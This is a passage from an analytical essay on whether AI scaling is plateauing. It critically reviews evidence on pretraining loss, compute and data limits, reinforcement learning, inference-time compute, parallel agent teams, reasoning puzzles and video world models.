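The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model is useful. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a piece of reasoning right, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 10% to 60%. The model now usually succeeds at that reasoning instead of usually failing, but the average loss falls by only 0.0018, about a fortieth of what Chinchilla would gain from ten times the computing power. Another model might lower its loss forty times as much by learning to predict licence notices and postal addresses, without users noticing. So the scaling law can hold exactly whether models become more useful rapidly or hardly at all.

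The scaling law would fail if a larger model, trained on enough fresh text of the same quality, finished with a higher loss than the formula predicts. One bad training run would be weak evidence of failure, but a gap that widened with every increase in size would be strong evidence.

People who say "scaling has ended" often don't mean that a scaling law has failed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead, and that two OpenAI releases then seemed to confirm it. GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people in February 2025, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI companies' computing power, objected to this usage in an online discussion in late 2025. A scaling law describes what a given amount of computing power would achieve, so a developer's decision to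 use less, or a shortage of chips or text, can't refute it. He accepted that scaling could end in a practical sense if developers could no longer use the law to make better models.

### A wall on one benchmark

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, tried to turn the loss formula into a forecast of test scores. He used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. He drew an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and found that it levelled off near 95%. On this curve, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ operations, about 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. He concluded that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

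An S-shaped curve always levels off, and two points are too few to determine its height, steepness and position, so the ceiling near 95% is mostly an assumption. It might be a good one, since a perfect model would score about 95% if 5% of the official answers were wrong, but the ceiling would then come from errors in the exam rather than a limit on the models.

Shukla also used 0.34 as the exponent for computing power, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula 0.34 is α, the exponent for model size. The exponent for computing power is about 0.15. He varied his figure by 25% either way to allow for uncertainty, but even the low end of that range is well above 0.15. With an exponent of 0.34, ten times the computing power leaves only 46% of the reducible loss, when it should leave about 70%, so his curve uses up the available improvement much too early.

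One of the two anchor points looks wrong as well. Shukla puts the training compute of Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ operations. Meta said it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens come to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That would put the anchors less than a factor of two apart in compute, not the factor of ten he uses. The other anchor, a Claude model, is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't publish the training compute of its Claude models.

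Much of the flattening would appear even if the curve were right, because no score can exceed 100%. If every tenfold increase in computing power halved a model's errors, its score would rise from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Each gain would be half the previous one, although the model was improving at a constant rate. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, Shukla's gains fall by three-quarters, from 12 points to 3. But the remaining errors also fall by about half, from 10 points to 5, so the gains fall only by half relative to those errors. On a logarithmic scale, the 100% limit therefore accounts for roughly half of the slowdown, and his choice of a ceiling near 95% produces the rest.

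By Shukla's figures, raising a model's MMLU-Pro score from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the computing power. That halves the errors, a much better return than the pretraining law gives for loss. His curve also reaches 90% at about the computing power he assigns to Claude 4.1, so AGI had more or less arrived in 2025 by his proxy. He is right that larger models could not gain many more points on MMLU-Pro, but a harder exam would be needed to show whether they were still improving. Shukla expects further progress from better architectures, post-training and more computing power at inference.

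### How much more computing power is coming

Nesov estimated in late 2025 that developers would train models with 100 to 400 times the computing power of the best models then in use, probably between 2029 and 2031. He thought training those earlier models had taken 10 to 25 times as much computing power as training the original GPT-4. Developers have presumably achieved part of the projected increase since he wrote. Under the pretraining law, the full increase would leave between 34% and 49% of the reducible loss, depending on the exponents and the size of the increase.

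The research organisation Epoch AI had reached a similar figure using a different method. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) examined electricity, chips, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is roughly 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's training run used. Nesov expects an increase of 2,000 to 10,000 times between 2022 and 2030, so Epoch's estimate is at the top of his range.

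The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues gave for hardware and investment provide a rough check. Together they imply 3.75-fold growth a year, so a hundredfold increase would take about three and a half years and a 400-fold increase about four and a half. Counting from the end of 2025, those increases would be reached in 2029 and 2030. These estimates are not independent, since they all draw on the same recent boom, and any of the inputs could run short before then.

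### Text

If model size and training text grow at the same rate, 100 to 400 times the computing power requires 10 to 20 times the text. LeCun's figure for a typical LLM was 20 trillion tokens, so the larger models would need 200 to 400 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), also at Epoch AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

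Nesov thinks a shortage of text may already be a problem for models that use 2026 levels of computing power, and will probably be a serious one by 2028 to 2030, even if developers train on the same text several times. He isn't confident, because his estimate relies on published research from a period when almost everyone assumed that text was unlimited, and labs now looking for ways around the shortage may find some.

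According to the formula, a limit on text might do only modest damage. If a developer could never use more than 300 trillion tokens, the loss added by limited text would stop falling at about 0.04 with Hoffmann and colleagues' values, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, or at about 0.01 with the corrected values. But the estimates for 300 trillion tokens extend the formula to hundreds of times more text than any model in the fit was trained on, and small differences in loss can matter a great deal.

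Developers can also train on images, video and audio, which Sevilla and colleagues thought might triple the supply of data. Synthetic data, which models generate, has no obvious limit on quantity, but it is easiest to use where it can be checked. If a model writes a million programs, developers can test them and discard the ones that fail, and the rest will be more reliable than the model's usual output. No such test exists for essays about the causes of the First World War, and a model can't learn new facts by training on its own unchecked essays. Synthetic data therefore seems more likely to produce uneven progress than to make up for the shortage of text in every subject.

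### Chips, electricity and money

A shortage of chips explains much of the pause in pretraining during 2024 and 2025. Transformer's article reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100, its successor, is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would need about 800,000 of them for months. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ operations would probably have occupied half of them for three months, and the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You considered such a run "pretty irresponsible". Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models, according to Transformer.

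You also thought it was unrealistic to expect a model a hundred times larger every two years, since a developer's capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be possible, with capacity growing roughly fivefold a year. On that schedule, a forecaster could infer almost nothing from two years without a much larger model.

Developers also need suitable hardware to run a model after training it. A very large model runs efficiently only on machines that link many chips closely together. Nesov thought most of the hardware arriving in 2026, except Google's newest chips, would suit models designed for 2024 levels of training compute. He didn't expect large numbers of Nvidia machines suited to bigger models until about 2029. A developer might therefore train a very large model and find it too expensive to offer to the public.

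Electricity was one of the tightest limits in Sevilla and colleagues' analysis. They thought a single site might get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers could use more power by splitting a training run across several sites. According to Nesov, continuing the trend from 2022 to 2026 would require 5-gigawatt training systems in 2028, but he expected only 2 gigawatts by then and 5 around 2030. His range of 100 to 400 already includes this slowdown.

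A 5-gigawatt system would cost at least $50 billion a year, or $100 billion if the company spent the same amount on serving users. Nesov thought one leading company could plausibly afford something close to this by 2030. If an investment bubble burst first, he thought the total might be as little as a third of that. Progress is expensive because, under the pretraining law, loss falls slowly as computing power grows. For the same reason, cutting computing power to a third would raise reducible loss by only about 18%, so a financial crash would affect progress fairly little, at least as measured by loss.

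The period after the boom may matter more. Once companies can't increase their spending much further, computing power will grow only as fast as chips become cheaper. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, a hundredfold increase takes over eleven years. That would be an input limit, and progress would rely much more on using computing power more efficiently.

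### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of this progress came from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. Since losses on different texts aren't comparable, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

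Better training text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in text came from broader collection and more careful extraction and filtering. Developers can get more from a fixed supply of text by cleaning it, which makes the shortage of text slightly less worrying. But there may be less left to gain once a collection is clean, so past efficiency gains are a less certain guide to future ones.

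If the two factors multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Genewein and colleagues put algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year, which would be more than 700-fold over the same period. The definitions differ, and Patel and Han used only public methods and at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a hundred-millionth of a 10²⁷-operation run. Some methods may help only in large models, and laboratories don't publish their best ones. Still, a difference that large shows how uncertain any forecast of effective computing power is. Algorithms alone would give a hundredfold gain in a little over four years at the faster rate and in about seven at the slower one.

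### OpenAI's perplexity series

Until recently, outsiders had to infer the returns to pretraining from indirect evidence, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their losses. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is e raised to the power of the average loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Microsoft has also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample.

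| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the two can't be compared directly.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a sharp bend in the 13-model series. Two straight lines fitted to the series show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing AI research, although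 it says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as support for his title, and for 2026 that seems right. Before then, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 had scored little better than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier. Someone who saw only those results in December 2025 might reasonably have concluded that pretraining was finished, and would have been proved wrong within months. OpenAI had mostly stopped enlarging its pretraining runs, so the flat scores were not a capability plateau as defined earlier.

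Loss and usefulness diverged widely over the same period. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mainly through training after pretraining and longer reasoning, which don't change the pretrained network's loss. GPT-4.5 disappointed people when it came out, even though its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Its pretraining had worked, but people compared it with smaller models that had learned to reason.

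There are several reasons to be cautious about the bend itself. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. This change could hide some real progress in the flat years and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it can't explain the fall during 2026 if the method stayed the same that year. Training on a larger share of code could also lower the loss without making the model better at anything else.

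The series also doesn't test the scaling law, because OpenAI plotted the losses against dates rather than computing power. Nor does the company know the floor, which is E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. With their exponent as an illustration, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would require 6 times the effective computing power if the floor is 0.3, about 20 times if it is 0.5, and about 270 times if it is 0.65. Without knowing the floor and the computing power behind each model, an outsider can't say whether OpenAI got more or less from its investment than the law predicts.

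Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. He says the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once it adopted a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. But he concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what the next ones will be. Methods for later training and reasoning were improving at the same time, so they may have contributed as much to the mathematics as the lower loss did.

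A model would take about five or six months to go from 0.76 to Pachocki's range at the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, or around three years at the earlier pace. The faster estimate extrapolates a trend that covers less than a year and only a handful of models.

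## Experiments on reinforcement learning and reasoning

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, LLMs have improved largely through reinforcement learning on checkable problems and longer reasoning before each answer. Both take computing power, so researchers can plot ability against it, as they do for pretraining, and see whether the curve levels off. Several curves do, but it is harder to tell whether the cause is the model, the training method or the test.

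### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions that a model finds. It might therefore make a model reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, without teaching it to solve others. Pretraining would then limit what any later training could achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of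 university-level science problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score with one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, whereas the trained model can solve only A.

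Lucky guesses might explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME, a school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and usually found at least one with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes a set of tests. The result seems real for these models. But they also found that training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve, so the limit applied to a particular kind of reinforcement learning, not to everything developers do after pretraining.

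Longer training gave a different result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as maths and code. The starting model failed some puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved them almost every time. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths problems, however, the trained model solved fewer than the starting model when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

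Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model became better at combining three or more, although it had not trained on such problems. Training on single functions did not have this effect. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, at least in a very artificial setting. All three studies used small models and far less training than the leading companies use, and none shows how far a company could get with thousands of varied training environments.

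### A fitted ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to find out how performance changes as training continues. They trained mainly on maths problems, with a model of 8 billion weights, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate on new problems after training with computing power C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its eventual gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times C_mid.

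The best recipe found had a ceiling of about 61%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well, so developers may be able to use such curves to plan training runs.

But the fitted ceiling, A, depended on the training recipe. It rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers computed the network's final layer at higher numerical precision. A larger model trained with the same recipe had a ceiling of about 71%. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, whereas many other changes only affected how quickly the model approached it. Someone who had fitted the curve before the change in precision would have concluded that the model could never solve more than about half of the problems. The formula also has a ceiling built in, so a good fit can't show that one exists.

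### Ord's estimate of the cost

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that cost will limit reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he drew on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from roughly 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference and about 16 for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain.

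Ord then used earlier estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000 times improves a model about as much as increasing pretraining compute 100 times, which is roughly the gap between one numbered GPT model and the next. If a gain takes three tenfold increases in inference compute, it takes six in reinforcement learning compute, or a factor of 1,000,000.

Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, using ten times as much for reinforcement learning raises the total training bill by 9%. If the two use equal amounts, the same tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Since reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training have begun to match pretraining in computing power, Ord concluded that the period of cheap gains was nearly over.

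Ord's conclusion about rising compute requirements is sound, but his figure of a million is fragile because it rests on one exam and on charts that don't label the amounts of computing power. He also reaches it by squaring an earlier estimate, which magnifies any error. If matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining took 300 times the inference compute rather than 1,000 times, the answer would be 90,000. Ord also holds the training recipe fixed, although Khatri and colleagues found that a change in numerical precision could matter more than a great deal of extra training.

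Ord also argues that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to write longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of the preview version of o3 that did very well on Chollet's puzzles. It had to write an enormous amount of text to solve a task that he thinks a person would do for less than $5.

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 on whether this burden persists. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance has fallen very fast. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, estimated that the o3 preview cost about $4,500 per task for a score of 88%. A year later, in December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per task. Developers can collect long, successful chains of reasoning and train the next model on them, so that it reaches the answer in fewer steps. But users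 who want the best available performance on the hardest problems will have to pay high prices again with each new model, even as last year's performance becomes cheap. Ord's point about cost is therefore a stronger prediction for the most capable models than for everyday use.

### Longer reasoning

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run one of the broadest tests of inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, from early 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit multiple answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct. When the context window filled, the software replaced earlier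 material with a summary.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
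| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget. The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the maximum. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a separate set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million.

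On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. They may lack medical knowledge that more thinking can't supply, but McFadyen and colleagues say the AI grader or their software could also be responsible. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. But the test had only 12 problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to one or two problems, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

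In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from longer runs. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 496 search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Every agent had the tools for all the tasks at once and had to work out which ones it needed. To measure the effect of more work, the researchers told an agent to continue whenever it tried to stop, until it had filled a set amount of context.

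Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and sometimes it fell from the start. For one Qwen model on search tasks, each increase in context up to 112,000 tokens brought a significant gain, but the increase to 128,000 did not. Some agents abandoned correct answers as the record of their work grew. Progress summaries by the agent or feedback from GPT-5 could raise scores but did not prevent the levelling off.

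The two studies differ partly because they score success differently. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if a model had submitted the right answer at any point, so their curves can't fall. Li and colleagues scored the agent's final answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can keep the best attempt, and will see results similar to McFadyen's. A lawyer who asks an agent for advice has no such tests, and may get a bad answer even though the agent had reached a good one earlier.

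Making several separate attempts at a task runs into the same difficulty. In Li and colleagues' study, allowing four attempts instead of one raised by about half the share of tasks that models solved at least once. But the models often failed to pick the correct attempt, and GPT-5 was generally worse at picking it than the models themselves. Longer reasoning is therefore more likely to produce uneven progress than steady gains in every kind of work.

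### More agents

A developer can also run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for its claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and people who expect AI research to speed up dramatically often imagine millions of AI agents doing it. Ramez Naam, a futurist, argued in October 2026 that running agents in parallel adds speed more than intelligence, and that the returns from adding more agents diminish very sharply.

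He compares several ways output could grow with the number of agents. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, and in the worst cases each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. He thinks the evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. By contrast, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

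The most detailed experiment on this question partly supports him. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with 27 billion weights work on 12 tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising mathematical proofs. Every agent had 12 hours and could check its score automatically. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that a hundred did. On the four tasks where the researchers tried a single large team, the team's score fell as it grew from 64 agents to 100.

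Independent agents level off for a simple statistical reason. If their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. More exact calculations put the best of 10 attempts about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the previous one, which puts independent agents in the worst of Naam's categories.

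But Wang and colleagues got better results from the same hundred agents by splitting them into ten teams of ten, letting the members of each team share notes, and keeping the best result. On average this scored 27% higher than a hundred independent agents. On the task of formalising a theorem by Carleson, the best independent agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Sharing notes raised the average result, and with ten teams there was still a chance that one would do unusually well by luck. The teams' average advantage grew from 10% with ten agents in total to 27% with a hundred, although their gains would presumably level off too.

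Training can also make teams of agents more effective. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train groups in which one agent could hire up to eight others, and rewarded all of them for the group's result. The groups' average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Two models without this training did worse in groups than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, using the same group software. Tests of models not trained to cooperate may therefore understate what teams can do.

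Even so, most of the benefit came from using more tokens. The trained model's groups scored 3.6 points higher on average than a single agent, but a single agent that used as many tokens closed about four-fifths of that gap. The groups reached similar scores in about a third of the time. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also found that teams beat single agents, but at a much higher cost. The gains were largest on the easier tasks, which fits Naam's view that extra agents help least with hard problems.

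Results from the leading companies show a similar pattern. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 improved most when it went from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did much better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI said he had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes result needed 10,000 agents. He credited the underlying model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". But Understanding AI also describes a study from Microsoft and Berkeley in which a team of agents finished a task that a single agent never completed, even with plenty of time.

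Ord has estimated the exponent for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred times as many agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast. Under Chan and colleagues' assumption, a hundred times the research labour would make software improve about 570 times as fast. The two quantities aren't quite the same, but a gap this large matters for forecasts of automated AI research.

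Naam's case is strong for the systems people have tested. His claims about a billion agents are much weaker, because they extend curves measured on about a hundred agents by a factor of ten million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide and coordinate work as a technology that can improve. If so, forecasters need to know how fast it improves as well as how many agents a company can afford. Faster research can also increase ability if it produces a better model.

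### Unfamiliar problems

All of these gains could still depend on problems that resemble the training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, seemed to show that reasoning models fail completely once a problem gets hard enough. It tested them on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

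"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, with up to 64,000 tokens for an answer. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's success rate fell to zero. Reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

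Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude and later described as partly a joke. He had two good objections. Some of the larger versions of the river-crossing puzzle have no solution, and a full list of moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would exceed the token limit, since it would take over 300,000 tokens at ten per move. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, they wrote one easily.

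But the token limit doesn't explain every failure, because the models also failed at 10 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. Models did solve river crossings with more than a hundred pairs of people when a solution existed.

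Small errors explain much of the apparent collapse. If a model gets each move wrong 0.5% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves the 7-disk puzzle 53% of the time, the 8-disk puzzle 28% and the 10-disk puzzle 0.6%. Its success rate falls only because larger puzzles take more moves. LeCun's formula applies here, since its assumptions are roughly true, but it doesn't explain why models wrote less on the harder puzzles.

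Software can largely remove this kind of error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a small model choose one move at a time, with repeated votes on each move. The system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers supplied the method for choosing each move, so the experiment tested carrying out a plan rather than finding one. Most of the dispute over Hanoi is also about carrying out a plan, since the solution is in many textbooks. Apple's experiment showed that 2025 models were poor at long, exact procedures without tools, but it is much weaker evidence about whether LLMs can handle something new.

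A test from 2026 comes closer to that question. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in his newsletter. An agent must estimate the thermal properties of an unknown material, with margins of error, and predict a measurement that it can't make. It gets a computer simulation of how heat moves through the sample, the results of one heating experiment, and the chance to design four more. The agent doesn't know that the simulation may be wrong, for example because the real sample contains a glued joint or loses heat through its sides.

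When the simulation left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting. So more inference compute helped some models notice that the tool they had been told to use was wrong, which is a better sign of flexible reasoning than solving a textbook puzzle. But this is one experiment in a well-known branch of physics. The agents had to discover which known effect was missing, which didn't require the kind of new concept that Ruthenis thinks LLMs can't produce.

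The software around a model can matter just as much on unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a later set of Chollet's tests, consists of small games without instructions. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its oldest moves, while the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the change was reasonable, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

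### When a flat curve would be evidence against the approach

A limit on one training recipe does not establish a limit on the whole approach. Test scores are especially likely to mislead, because the choice of tests affects the shape of the score curve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that nobody publishes a test that models already pass. Designers choose problems that current models mostly fail, so scores climb and then flatten near the maximum whether AI is improving quickly or slowly.

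A performance ceiling would be evidence of a limit on the current approach only if it stayed when researchers changed the training recipe, the model and the supporting software, and if it remained well below what skilled people score on the same test. On FrontierMath, the later models in McFadyen and colleagues' study kept improving at budgets where the oldest had stopped, so the ceiling moved within a year.

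All six models levelled off early on HealthBench, which makes it the best candidate for a fixed ceiling. But when the researchers divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts and kept the best answer, the share of conversations reaching their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often produce a better answer than the one they gave after a single long attempt, though a doctor using such a model would still need some way to recognise the better answer.

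## Experiments on diffusion models

LLMs learn about the physical world mostly from descriptions of it. Video shows things people rarely write down, such as how cloth folds and water spills. Some researchers therefore expect a model that can generate convincing video to have learned how the world works, and think it could supply what text lacks. The idea is older than today's video generators, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text to video generator* notes, but OpenAI made it famous in February 2024 with Sora, a diffusion model that generated up to a minute of video from a written prompt.

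OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called scaling video generation models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". When OpenAI announced Sora, it described the ability to simulate the real world as an important milestone towards AGI. OpenAI's evidence was a set of example videos. Objects stayed in place as the camera moved around them, and a man's bites left marks on a burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora both rendered the game and controlled the player. OpenAI admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that food did not always change when someone ate it, but it gave no error rates.

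Examples like these can't show why a video looks right. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple might fall because the model has learned how objects move, or just because the prompt described it falling.

### Learning a law or copying a case

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, separated these possibilities by training video diffusion models from scratch on videos from a simple two-dimensional physics simulator, so they knew everything the models had been trained on. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways and falling. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. They then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames and compared them with the simulator's.

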